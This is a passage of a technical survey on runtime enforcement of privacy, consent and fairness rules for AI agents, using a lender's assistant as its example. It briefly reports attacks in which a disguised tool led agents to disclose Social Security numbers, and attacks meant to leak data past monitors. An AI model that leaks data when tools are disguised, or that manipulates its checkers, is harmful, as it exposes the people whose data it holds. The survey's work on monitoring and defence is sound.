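"The lender eventually answers every application" is not a safety property, because no delay, however long, violates it. Suppose an application arrives on 1 March and the lender has not replied two years later. The applicant has good reason to complain, but the lender could still answer tomorrow, so the trace does not yet violate the rule.

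Rules that no finite trace can violate are called liveness properties. Every finite trace has some continuation that complies:

$$\forall \text{ finite } \sigma\ \ \exists \tau \text{ extending } \sigma:\ \tau\in P$$

A monitor that only reports violations doesn't help either, because its verdict on this rule would always be "not yet known". Many requirements mix the two types. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) write in *More Enforceable Security Policies* that any rule about single traces can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

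A deadline turns the lender's rule into a safety property:

```
ALWAYS (FORALL applicant.
  applies(applicant) IMPLIES
    EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] answers(applicant))
```

If 30 days pass without an answer, the lender has broken the rule and no later answer can repair that. But an enforcer that can only halt the assistant can't prevent this, because time keeps passing after the assistant stops. Schneider recognised this exception. Halting can enforce a limit counted in program steps, since a halted program takes no more steps, but not a limit counted in seconds. To meet a real deadline, the enforcer must be able to send the answer itself.

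### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed a more powerful enforcer, the edit automaton. It can suppress an action without halting the system, and it can insert actions. By combining the two, it can hold an action back, let the system continue as if the action had happened, and release it once the whole sequence complies. With the receipt rule, this looks as follows:

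| The assistant attempts | The enforcer releases | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(881)` | nothing | `pay(881)` |
| `receipt(881)` | `pay(881), receipt(881)` | nothing |
| `pay(882)` | nothing | `pay(882)` |
| nothing more | nothing | `pay(882)` |

Payment 882 never goes out because its receipt never arrives. The enforcer is sound, and it is also transparent as long as the assistant handles one payment at a time.

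Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce renewal properties, provided that software can check whether a finite trace complies with the rule and that the rule allows doing nothing. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are rules that require a transaction to either be completed or not happen at all.

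However, the receipt rule fails the definition if payments overlap. Suppose the assistant always starts a new payment before it issues the previous receipt:

```
pay(1), pay(2), receipt(1), pay(3), receipt(2), pay(4), receipt(3), ...
```

Every payment gets its receipt, so the infinite trace complies. But from the first payment on, at least one receipt is always missing. An enforcer that waits until the trace so far complies would therefore hold back every payment forever. It could avoid this by releasing each payment together with its receipt, but only if changing the order of the events does no harm.

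A more serious limitation is that many actions can't be held back without the system detecting it. Ligatti and colleagues note, for example, that an enforcer can't report an email as sent, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. The lender's assistant has the same problem if the receipt must include a confirmation number from the bank, because the number doesn't exist until the payment has gone out.

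Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, therefore studies enforcers that must decide before each irreversible action an AI agent takes. Ray proves that, if the predicates are always correct, these enforcers can enforce exactly the satisfiable safety properties that their memory can track. In Ray's example, an edit automaton can enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", but these enforcers can't. Letting them substitute one action for another doesn't let them enforce more rules, although it may make them less disruptive.

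### Events that an enforcer cannot control

Schneider's result means that a halting enforcer can't enforce anything except safety properties, but it can't enforce all of those either. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, worked out which ones it can enforce by separating events that an enforcer can prevent from events that it can only observe. They compare two safety properties:

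- After a failure, nobody may log in for three minutes.
- The system must deliver every request within three minutes.

An enforcer can't prevent the failure, but it can refuse the login that would break the login rule. A tick of the clock breaks the delivery rule, and no enforcer can prevent that tick. In general, a blocking enforcer can enforce a rule exactly when every violation can be traced to an event that the enforcer can prevent, software can determine whether a finite trace can still comply, and the empty trace complies.

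Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2022), in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, also considered events that the enforcer can trigger. They call an event suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it and causable if the enforcer can make it happen. All other events are only observable. In their example, an enforcer that controls a set of doors can close a door or keep it closed, but it can't hold a door open or stop people from knocking. It therefore can't enforce "nobody ever knocks", even though that is a safety property.

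At the lender, payments and marketing uses of data are suppressable, while deleting a file and sending a standard letter are causable. A customer's consent or withdrawal and a loan officer's approval are only observable. A rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must happen too" is enforceable only if A is suppressable or B is causable (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*). The payment rule meets this condition because the enforcer can hold the payment, even though it can't produce the approval. The rule "whenever a customer withdraws consent, a loan officer phones them" does not, because the enforcer can neither prevent the withdrawal nor make the officer call.

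Causable events make deadlines enforceable. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the system must delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. When a request arrives on day 10, the enforcer records an obligation with 30 days left and counts down. If the system deletes the data on its own, the enforcer does nothing. Otherwise it triggers the deletion on day 40, just before the clock moves to day 41.

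The enforcer must be fast enough to act between two ticks of the clock. If $t$ is the time between ticks, this requires

$$t > \delta_S + 2\,\delta_{S\leftrightarrow E} + \delta_E,$$

where $\delta_S$ is the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the enforcer's commands, $\delta_{S\leftrightarrow E}$ is the longest communication delay between the two, and $\delta_E$ is the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. With a clock that counts days this is trivial, but with one that counts milliseconds it may not be.

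A rule that requires a response needs a deadline, even when the enforcer can cause that response. An enforcer for "the system eventually deletes the data" could always wait one more day and never act. If it chose a date itself, it would interfere with traces in which the system would have deleted the data a little later. Whoever writes the rule might as well specify the date. Hublet and colleagues prove that in their model only safety properties can have a transparent enforcer.

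The response also has to be useful when a machine triggers it. The lender's enforcer can send a letter on day 30, but it can't make a loan officer assess the application. If the rule requires only an answer, the enforcer can satisfy it with an automatic rejection.

### Deciding whether a rule is enforceable

Software that checks whether a rule is enforceable before deployment would be useful. Basin and colleagues showed that this check is possible for temporal formulas without variables, even those with deadlines, although the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. First-order temporal logic allows variables such as `applicant` or `payment`. Hublet and colleagues proved in 2022 that no program can decide for every such formula whether it is enforceable, even if the rules depend only on the present and the past.

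A simplified rule for the doors shows the difficulty. The rule is "nobody knocks unless F was true one step earlier", where F is some complicated statement about which doors were opening. If F is true in every possible situation, nothing can break the rule, so it is trivially enforceable. If F can be false, a knock can break the rule. The enforcer can't prevent knocks, and it can't keep F true without blocking door openings that the rule allows, so the rule is unenforceable. Deciding whether the rule is enforceable therefore requires deciding whether F is always true, and no program can do that for every first-order formula.

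Hublet and colleagues avoid the problem with a restricted syntax, which they call guarded formulas. The author describes what a violation looks like, and the enforced rule is that this never happens. Every way of violating the rule must include a "guard", which is either a suppressable event that happens or a causable event that fails to happen. The permitted descriptions $\psi$ are:

$$\psi ::= \text{false} \;\mid\; s(\ldots) \;\mid\; \neg c(\ldots) \;\mid\; \psi\land\varphi \;\mid\; \psi\lor\psi \;\mid\; \exists x.\,\psi$$

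Here $s$ is a suppressable event, $c$ is a causable event, and $\varphi$ can be any formula, as long as the description as a whole does not depend on the future. The lender's consent rule fits this pattern:

```
ALWAYS NOT (EXISTS applicant, data.
  uses(applicant, data, "marketing")
  AND NOT ((NOT withdraws(applicant, "marketing"))
             SINCE consents(applicant, "marketing")))
```

The guard is `uses`. The enforcer can always prevent the violation by suppressing the use, however complicated the rest of the formula is. A program can check for the guard by reading through the formula, without solving any hard logical problem.

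Hublet and colleagues proved that every enforceable rule in the class they studied is equivalent to a guarded one, so in principle the restriction doesn't reduce what a monitor can enforce. A person may have to find the guarded version in practice, though. For example, "if somebody knocks, somebody knocks" can't be violated and is therefore enforceable, but the description of its violation, "somebody knocks and nobody knocks", contains no guard. The equivalent guarded rule is `ALWAYS NOT false`. Software can find some of these rewritings but not all, because otherwise it could decide which rules are enforceable.

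### Rules about information flow

All the rules so far can be judged from a single trace. Some important privacy and fairness requirements can't be.

Suppose the lender decides that an applicant's health record must not influence the interest rate. The trace shows that the assistant read the record of an applicant with diabetes and offered 7%. The assistant complies if it offers everyone 7%, but violates the rule if it would have offered the same person 5% without the diabetes. The trace is identical in both cases, so an enforcer that sees only this trace can't tell whether the assistant complied. Schneider made the same point about information-flow rules in general, because they depend on what would have happened in other possible runs. Rules that relate several runs are called hyperproperties.

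Blocking actions can create a violation of such a rule. Suppose the assistant picks an interest rate of 5% or 7% at random, regardless of the applicant's health. If an enforcer then blocks some of the 5% offers to applicants with diabetes because of another rule, the interest rate starts to reveal information about health. Blocking more actions can never violate a safety property.

An enforcer can enforce more rules if it observes several runs at once. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) presents one that compares a fixed number of runs side by side and corrects their outputs. The paper also shows that enforcement is undecidable in general when runs arrive one after another with no limit on their number, though it gives methods for simpler cases.

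The lender could use the side-by-side approach by running two copies of the assistant, one with the health record and one without it. If the two offers differ, the enforcer replaces the offer from the copy that saw the record. If it only withheld that offer, the applicant could infer from the silence that the record had mattered. The method roughly doubles the computation, and it fails if another document in the file also mentions the illness.

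The more common substitute is to track which data influenced which output, a technique known as taint tracking. In *Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023), the software that runs an application labels every input and passes the labels on to everything computed from it. When the application produces an output, the trace records which inputs may have influenced it. An ordinary formula can then express the lender's rule:

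```
ALWAYS (FORALL applicant, offer, record.
  (sendsOffer(applicant, offer) AND healthRecord(record))
    IMPLIES NOT influences(record, offer))
```

The enforcer can apply this formula to a single trace but is no longer transparent with respect to the original requirement. A label shows that the record went into the computation, not that it changed the result. If the assistant reads the record and then offers the same 7% it offers everyone else, the enforcer may still block the offer. Bauer and colleagues call this conservative enforcement, because the enforcer applies a stricter rule that implies the intended one. That implication holds only if the software labels every path from the record to the offer. Otherwise, forbidden influence can still get through.

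### Rules about statistics

Statistical fairness also depends on more than one trace. "Applicants from groups A and B have the same chance of approval" describes how the assistant would treat everyone who might apply, not any particular list of decisions. Ligatti and colleagues give the similar example of a rule that secret keys must be uniformly distributed, which can't be checked on one run because a uniform distribution could produce any key.

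In the lender's earlier figures, the assistant approved 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 16 of 40 from group B, a gap of 20 points. An assistant that approved every applicant with the same 51% probability would produce a gap at least that large in about 6% of samples of this size. The figures are therefore some evidence of unequal treatment but don't prove it, and equal approval rates wouldn't prove equal treatment either.

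The usual substitute is a limit on the observed counts, such as the lender's approval-gap rule. This limit is a safety property of a single trace, and tools exist for such rules. EnfGuard, the enforcer from *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, supports counts and averages in its formulas and handled maximum rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second in tests.

Replacing the latest decision isn't always enough, however. Suppose the assistant has approved 30 of 50 applicants in group A and 14 of 40 in group B, and the last decision before a review concerns an applicant from group B. Even if the enforcer approves that applicant, group B's approval rate rises only to 15 in 41, or 36.6%, which is still 23.4 points below group A's. The enforcer should have intervened earlier, and fairness shields are designed to calculate when to intervene.

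A limit on counts can both miss unequal treatment and block sound decisions, whereas complete influence tracking errs only by blocking too much. If the assistant's true approval rates are 60% and 45%, it treats the groups unequally but will usually stay below the 20-point limit. An assistant that treats both groups equally will sometimes exceed the limit by chance, and the enforcer will then override sound decisions. Larger samples help with both errors because they allow a tighter limit. With 5,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3 points in only about 0.3% of samples.

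## How are privacy rules enforced?

Most privacy rules restrict what happens to data after a person hands it over, so enforcing them requires knowing where each piece of data came from. Taint tracking can provide this information. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet and colleagues built it into WebTTC+, an environment for web applications. WebTTC+ enforces rules on consent and purpose, as well as people's rights to access, correct and erase their data and to restrict or object to its use.

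### Tag, track, check

Suppose an applicant, Ana, types her email address into the lender's form. A browser extension gives the address a new tag, 17, and reports to the enforcer which purposes Ana has consented to. The extension then sends the address and its tag to the application, which cannot process them until the enforcer has recorded Ana's consent and the collection of her address.

The application runs in a Python-like language that tracks the tags. If a program uses Ana's address and her income (tagged 18) to assign her to a customer group, the assignment carries the tags of both, in memory and in the database.

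The enforcer checks the rules when the application produces an output, and the application must state the purpose of that output. If it tries to send a marketing offer based on Ana's customer group, WebTTC+ reports that items 17 and 18 are about to be used for marketing. If either use would break a rule, the enforcer suppresses the output.

An application can therefore compute anything from Ana's data as long as no result leaves the application. The GDPR defines processing more broadly, but Hublet and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter for rules about purpose. Data that never influences an output can hardly be necessary, so processing it violates a different principle, data minimisation, which allows a company to process only the data it needs.

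### The purpose rule

The formula for purpose-based use is a guarded formula, so it describes a violation. With shortened names, it reads:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varphi_{\text{Purp}} = \exists p,t,u,s.\;& \text{Use}(p,t)\;\land\;\blacklozenge\,\text{Collect}(u,t,s)\\
&\land\;\neg\Big(\big(\neg\text{Revoke}(u,p,t)\;\hat{\mathsf S}\;\text{Consent}(u,p,t)\big)\;\lor\;\exists g.\;\blacklozenge\,\text{LegalGround}(g,t,s)\Big)
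\end{aligned}
$$

Here $p$ is a purpose, $t$ a tag, $u$ a person and $g$ a legal ground other than consent, such as a contract. The flag $s$ marks specially protected data, such as health data. The diamond means "once in the past", and $\hat{\mathsf S}$ is SINCE with the extra condition that no revocation arrives at the same moment as the consent.

A violation occurs when the application uses a data item it collected from a person, has no current consent on record from that person for the purpose of that use, and has never claimed another legal ground for the item. The collection condition ensures that only that person's consent counts. An earlier formalisation lacked this condition, so anyone's consent could have justified using another person's data.

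| Date | Event | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Ana consents to marketing use of item 17, and the lender collects it | Records both events |
| 10 March | The lender tries to use item 17 for marketing | Allows it, because the consent is current |
| 1 June | Ana revokes her consent | Records the event |
| 2 June | The lender tries to use item 17 for marketing | Suppresses it |

The formula would also allow the enforcer to prevent the violation on 2 June by adding a consent event in Ana's name, but that would make consent meaningless. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes their work on such tools, therefore treats consent as an event that the enforcer may only observe.

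The part about legal grounds is weaker. A claim includes the data item and the legal ground but no purpose. If the lender claims that it needs Ana's address to fulfil the loan contract, the published formula also lets it use the address for marketing after she has revoked her consent. WebTTC+ doesn't check whether the claim is valid, because Hublet and colleagues think no software can. If Ana objects, another part of the rule set forbids every later use of the address, including payment reminders, even if she consents again. Adding a purpose to claims and objections would at least limit each one to the purpose it specifies.

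### Erasure requests

To enforce the purpose rule, the enforcer only has to suppress events. For erasure it has to cause one. The GDPR requires a company to act on a request "without undue delay" and within one month, which becomes:

```
ALWAYS NOT (EXISTS person, tag.
  (NOT erases(tag)) SINCE[30 days or more] requestsErasure(person, tag))
```

If the application hasn't erased the item by the deadline, the enforcer triggers the erasure. WebTTC+ then finds every table, row and field that carries the tag, deletes each one or resets it to a default value, and runs a clean-up function if the developer has written one. When Ana has her income deleted, the customer group computed from it is deleted too. Another rule makes the enforcer notify every outside company with which the application has shared the item.

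The rule writer can choose any waiting time before erasure, up to 30 days. Hublet and colleagues think immediate erasure may be closest to the spirit of the law. Waiting the full 30 days would sometimes break the law, because a request made on 10 February is due on 10 March, only 28 or 29 days later. EnfPoly, the enforcer that WebTTC+ uses, acts only when it processes an event, so it could miss the deadline on a day with no events. The later tools WhyEnf and EnfGuard can act when time passes, even if no event occurs.

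Tags cause problems when data from several people is combined. A stored average over 10,000 applicants carries at least 10,000 tags, so a single erasure request resets the average until the application recomputes it. If Ana requests access to a score that the lender computed from her income and her husband's, showing it to her may reveal something about him. WebTTC+ gives consent priority over access and shows her only what his consent allows.

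### Cost and coverage

Hublet and colleagues moved three existing applications to WebTTC+: a microblog, a conference manager and a health-record manager. Privacy-specific code made up less than 10% of each program, or 10% to 15% excluding page templates. Ordinary tasks such as showing 30 messages or submitting a paper took less than 75 milliseconds, but up to about ten times as long as without enforcement. WebTTC+ spent 70% to 90% of its running time waiting for the enforcer's verdicts. The 2025 summary reports an overhead of at most 10 milliseconds, but in the original measurements that figure matches only the extra computation inside the application.

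WebTTC+ at least partly covers the GDPR articles cited in 66% of the violations in a public database of fines, so it could prevent at most that share. It does not cover security of processing (cited in 22% of cases), data minimisation (10%) or storage limitation, which bars companies from keeping data longer than necessary (9%). Hublet and colleagues treat security as a separate engineering problem. They consider the other two generally impossible to monitor, because a trace records that the lender used Ana's income but not whether it could have made the same decision without it.

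### Three frameworks on one test application

Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues compared WebTTC+ with two other frameworks in *Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant* (2025). With a legal expert, they derived 16 requirements from the GDPR that software can enforce. They then built a simple blog reader with a newsletter and ran it in each framework.

The other two frameworks are RuleKeeper and Fontus. With RuleKeeper, the developer lists which data each operation may use and for what purpose, and the framework blocks any other use. Fontus attaches permitted purposes and recipients to each piece of text, down to single characters. Two of the comparison's authors also helped build Fontus, but the comparison shows no obvious favouritism, since Fontus fully enforced the fewest requirements.

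| | RuleKeeper | Fontus | WebTTC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully enforced | Purpose limitation, data minimisation, lawfulness, confidentiality (but not integrity) | Purpose limitation, lawfulness | Lawfulness, consent handling, transparency, correction of data, data portability |
| Added response time, 500 users who all consent | 1.1 seconds (65%) | 3.5 seconds (1,335%) | Crashed with several users at once |
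| Added storage, 500 users | 0.12 MB (74%) | 11.4 MB (1,771%) | About 2.5 GB, nearly all reserved in advance by one database |

Each percentage compares an application running with a framework to the same application running without it. The frameworks also use different programming languages and databases, so the percentages don't show how much of the overhead comes from the enforcement method alone.

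None of the three fully enforced the other eight requirements, which include storage limitation and the rights to access and erasure. Kalinowski and colleagues applied a strict standard, though. WebTTC+ could erase data on request, but they counted its enforcement of erasure as incomplete because the law also requires erasure in some cases where nobody asks, such as when a person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains.

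WebTTC+ also failed on purpose limitation, although in the test it released data only for purposes to which users had consented. If a user switches on "marketing" in the browser extension, the consent applies to every field in the form, and the menu for choosing field by field is undocumented. The formula can distinguish Ana's email address from her income, but this is of little use if the extension reports the same consent for both. WebTTC+ also doesn't record the purpose for which it collected each item. Its developers acknowledged the limitation.

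RuleKeeper enforces an easier rule than data minimisation itself, so its success doesn't contradict the claim that nobody can monitor data minimisation. The developer lists the data each purpose may use, and the framework blocks anything else. In the test, it stopped a newsletter operation from fetching users' complete records because the list allowed only their email addresses. It can't detect when the list allows more data than a purpose needs.

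Kalinowski and colleagues conclude that none of the three frameworks is ready for deployment. They had to contact the developers of each one, mainly because documentation was missing and the published code didn't run without errors. Basin and colleagues describe a different tool, meant to save programmers work by generating the privacy checks from a description of the data and its permitted purposes. Sixty students built the same event-management application by hand and with the tool. With the tool they needed 33% less time, and their applications were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. The tool covers only consent and purpose, and it can block actions but not trigger them.

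### Rules inside the database

Another option is to enforce the rules where the data is stored, which requires no changes to the database itself. Stavrakakis, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems*, describe GDPRuler, an enforcer that sits between applications and a key-value store, a simple database that looks up each record by its name. GDPRuler stores the owner, permitted purposes, objections, recipients and expiry date with each record. When a service $K$ asks to read record $k$, the purpose rule is:

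$$\text{purposes}(K)\cap\text{purposes}(k)=\text{purposes}(K)$$

The owner must permit every purpose that the service has declared. GDPRuler also refuses the request if the record has expired, the owner has objected to the purpose or the service is not an approved recipient. A background process deletes expired records, so GDPRuler can enforce storage limitation once somebody has set an expiry date. A person still has to judge whether a retention period, such as 90 days, is necessary.

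GDPRuler reached about 61% of the normal database's throughput. Most of the loss came from running it in a confidential virtual machine, which uses hardware to keep even the cloud operator from reading or altering its memory. The GDPR checks added only 8.6% to the overhead. Operations such as finding all of one person's records took more than two seconds without special indexes and 13 to 105 milliseconds with them.

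This overhead looks much more practical than that of the tagging frameworks, but GDPRuler controls less. A service declares its own purpose, and Stavrakakis and colleagues treat application security as out of scope. If the lender's assistant requests Ana's income for a loan decision and then uses it to write a marketing email, GDPRuler checks only the request, which is permitted. WebTTC+ would block the email because the income would still carry its tag.

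### Checking an AI agent against a privacy policy

An AI agent receives personal data in prompts, files and tool results, usually without tags. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that tries to recognise the data in the text instead. The tool runs on the user's computer and compares what an agent does with the privacy policy of the company behind it, or with rules the user has written.

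AudAgent first has four language models separately read the policy and turn it into records with five fields: the type of data, how the company collects it, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. It then keeps the records on which at least three models agree. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a record that three of the four models agreed on would have a 94% chance of being correct. Real models share training data and make some of the same errors, so the true figure is probably lower.

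While the agent works, a program called Presidio searches its messages for names, email addresses and other personal data. AudAgent fills in the remaining fields from the context and checks each item against the policy, using a small state machine for each type of data. In one test, a user asked an agent to find more contact details for a friend but had forbidden it to disclose certain personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged the search request that contained the friend's address, and in blocking mode it would have stopped the request. Monitoring added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task.

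AudAgent can also enforce rules that a company's policy lacks. None of the four policies that Zheng and colleagues examined explicitly protected US Social Security numbers. All four agents they tested, which used now-old models, refused to enter such a number into a web search. When they disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files, two agents used it without warning and a third asked for confirmation first. A built-in AudAgent rule blocks the disclosure in every case.

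Recognizing personal data is the weakest part of the checks. On two sets of 100 texts, AudAgent found 75% and 52% of the personal data. Items that AudAgent misses never reach the state machine, so they go unchecked however strict the policy is.

Purposes are another weak point. Policies often state them vaguely, so AudAgent records only whether data is relevant to the agent's task, and it counts data as relevant if the agent uses it later in the task. If an agent passes on an address needlessly, AudAgent therefore still counts the address as relevant. The lender couldn't express its consent rule in terms of relevance, because the rule depends on whether the purpose is marketing.

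*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, an enforcer that assigns a purpose to each tool. C-Trace checks the whole conversation against rules on consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and erasure. If Ana's chat contains "I already consented to marketing yesterday", C-Trace doesn't count that as consent, because only the application's consent form can create a consent event.

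None of the test attacks on C-Trace succeeded when it recognized data types perfectly. When Kahani and colleagues kept the same rules but added 10% errors to the recognition of each type, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and up to 16% of harmless cases triggered a false alarm. AudAgent's detector missed 25% to 48% of the personal data in its tests, so C-Trace would probably let more attacks through if it relied on a similar detector.

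### What a tag means after a language model

Attaching tags at the source, as WebTTC+ does, would avoid the recognition problem. But tags are informative only if a program passes them on selectively. When ordinary code adds a salary and a bonus, the sum depends only on those two numbers. A language model's output, however, may depend on everything in its context, meaning all the text it is processing. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), passing tags through a language model remains an open problem, and the only option for now is to assume that the output carries the tags of all the inputs.

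This rule is safe but quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the lender's assistant reads 40 applicants' files for a weekly report and then, in the same session, drafts a marketing email to Ana. The email carries the tags of all 40 applicants. If each applicant has a 90% chance of having consented to marketing, the chance that all 40 have is only 1.5%, so the enforcer will almost certainly block the email even if it contains nothing about the others. Starting a new session for each applicant would solve this, except in tasks that require comparing applicants.

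Dropping the tags whenever the text looks harmless is unsafe, because an agent can also reveal data through its choices. If the assistant sends one standard letter to applicants with diabetes and another to everyone else, the recipient's bank or employer can learn the diagnosis from the letter even if it doesn't mention health. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES, an earlier tagging system for agents, for ignoring this kind of influence. It presents a small programming language for agents that tracks choices as well as content, and proves noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to what outsiders can observe. This guarantee does not solve the lender's problem of too many tags.

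*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the broad tags but adds a controlled way to remove them. Its system, FlowSeal, tags an agent's whole context as soon as the agent reads a protected record, and everything the agent writes inherits the tag. Ordinary code intercepts each outgoing message or shared document. Unless the data's owner has approved the recipient, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the agent's conversation, so an attacker can't use that conversation to manipulate it.

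FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. It cut the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5% against requests disguised as work on a shared document. The agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative defence. Shim and colleagues also prove that no protected information reaches an unapproved recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. The proof guarantees that the check takes place, but the decision to release data still depends on this learned model, which sometimes errs. The proof also covers only records that somebody has registered as sensitive.

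Researchers are also trying to measure influence more precisely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. The lender would have to decide how much information about Ana's income a marketing email may carry after she has refused, because neither her refusal nor the formula above sets a threshold. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Wen (2026) reconstructs influence from an agent's recorded runs by looking for similar meaning, effects on decisions and information that persisted in memory between sessions. On 400 test scenarios, Wen's tool traced data from untrusted sources to sensitive actions substantially better than FIDES did. The tool works only after a run is over, so an auditor could discover that Ana's income had shaped an email only after the email had been sent.

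## How are fairness rules enforced?

Fairness rules usually compare groups of people, while most privacy rules concern one person's data. When a rule compares groups, whether a decision is acceptable depends on earlier decisions and sometimes on later ones.

### Three measures built from counts

Cano and colleagues express three common fairness measures with running counts. Demographic parity is the one in the lender's approval-gap rule, which subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. The rates are $n_{A1}/n_A$ and $n_{B1}/n_B$, accepted applicants divided by all applicants so far. Disparate impact uses the same four counts but divides the rates instead of subtracting them:

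$$\text{disparate impact}=\frac{n_{B1}/n_B}{n_{A1}/n_A}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. At the lender's earlier approval rates of 60% and 40%, the ratio is 0.67. The two measures differ most when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the gap is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5.

Equal opportunity compares only people who deserved a positive decision. For a loan, these are the applicants who would repay:

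$$\text{equal opportunity gap}=\left|\frac{n'_{A1}}{n'_A}-\frac{n'_{B1}}{n'_B}\right|$$

The primes mark counts restricted to those applicants. Suppose 30 of the 50 applicants in group A would repay and the lender approved 27 of them, while 20 of the 40 in group B would repay and the lender approved 15. The rates are 90% and 75%, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

The lender can calculate the first two measures immediately after each decision. It can calculate equal opportunity only after borrowers repay or default, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Equal opportunity suits systems whose predictions come true or false whatever the system decides, such as a forecast of whether a defendant will commit another crime. The three measures can also conflict, so the lender may have to choose between them.

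### Estimating bias from a stream of decisions

Since chance alone can produce a gap, a monitor should show how much of the gap it could explain. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, describe monitors that report a range for the true gap after every decision. For demographic parity, the monitor pairs decisions about group A with decisions about group B and averages the difference. After $t$ pairs, the true gap lies within

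$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{2}{t}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of that average with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the average gap is 20 points and $\delta$ is 0.05, which gives 95% confidence. After 40 pairs the margin is 43 points, so the monitor can't even rule out that the assistant favours group B. After 400 pairs the margin is 14 points. The monitor can then rule out equal treatment, but not that the true gap is below the lender's 20-point limit. The formula is cautious because it has to hold whatever the true approval rates are.

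The 95% applies to each moment separately. A monitor that runs for years makes thousands of estimates, and Henzinger and colleagues show that its range will almost certainly miss the true value at some point. They offer a second range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the run. By their formula, the margin after 400 pairs is then about 30 points instead of 14, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 3,700 pairs instead of 740. A lender that only wants a figure for its quarterly report can use the narrower range, but one that sounds an alarm whenever the range leaves the permitted zone needs the wider one.

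These monitors assess the current run, not the system's average behaviour over all possible runs. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Picking a coin at random and tossing only that one is fair on average, but every sequence of tosses is heavily biased.

In the simplest lending example, the monitor takes about 13 millionths of a second per update. It is much less practical when hidden factors link one decision to the next, because it then needs an upper bound on how long those influences last, and a cautious bound makes the range very wide. In a simulated bank with 171 hidden states, reducing the margin to 10 points would have taken about a trillion observations.

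Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, handle the uncertain early period differently. Their monitor starts with a guess about each group's approval rate, as if it had already seen some imaginary applicants:

$$\text{estimated rate}=\frac{\text{accepted}+\gamma\kappa}{\text{seen}+\kappa}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the guessed rate and $\kappa$ is the number of imaginary applicants. With a guess of 50% and 24 imaginary applicants per group, rejecting a group's first real applicant lowers its rate to 48% instead of 0%. The method also understates a real gap at first. The lender's rates of 60% and 40% become 56.8% and 43.8%, a gap of 13 points instead of 20.

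Baumeister and colleagues tested this on a simulated company that hired 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the monitor raised constant alarms from about the 85th time step. It raised none for a company that hired 50% of each group.

They also replayed data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Their rule compared error rates between groups, including how often the tool gave a high-risk label to people who didn't reoffend within two years. Those errors can't be confirmed until the two years are over. Less than a month after the first two-year period ended, the monitor showed a gap above the limit between Black and white defendants. Baumeister and colleagues think the two-year wait matters little because courts use such tools for a long time. But the screenings in the dataset took place in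 2013 and 2014, so nearly all of them would have happened before the alarm.

Writing such rules used to be laborious. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, add probabilities to their rule language, RTLola, so that the lender's approval-gap rule takes one line:

```
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: groupA)
            - approved.prob(given: ¬groupA)) > 0.2
```

The monitor issues a warning when the condition after `trigger` becomes true. One half of the COMPAS rule shrank from 30 lines to 13. FairMon also plots the rates as they change, so that people who don't write rules can follow them.

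Outsiders can also use FairMon if the decisions are public. EU law requires large online platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, and Baumeister and colleagues applied FairMon to the Google Play Store's decisions from December 2025. Software alone handled more than 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% on weekends. A plausible explanation is that the German-speaking moderators don't work on weekends. FairMon can't confirm this, determine whether users were worse off, or change any of the decisions.

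### Fairness shields

A fairness shield makes the final decision on each applicant and can overrule the AI system's recommendation. For each applicant, it receives only the person's group, the recommendation and the cost of overruling it. Cano and colleagues set a hard limit on the gap between groups at the end of a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon. The shield follows the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that respect the limit in every possible run.

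Suppose the lender reviews its decisions after every ten applicants and allows a gap of 20 points. After nine of the ten, it has accepted 3 of 5 from group A and 1 of 4 from group B.

| Last applicant | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 4/6 against 1/4, gap 42 points | 3/6 against 1/4, gap 25 points |
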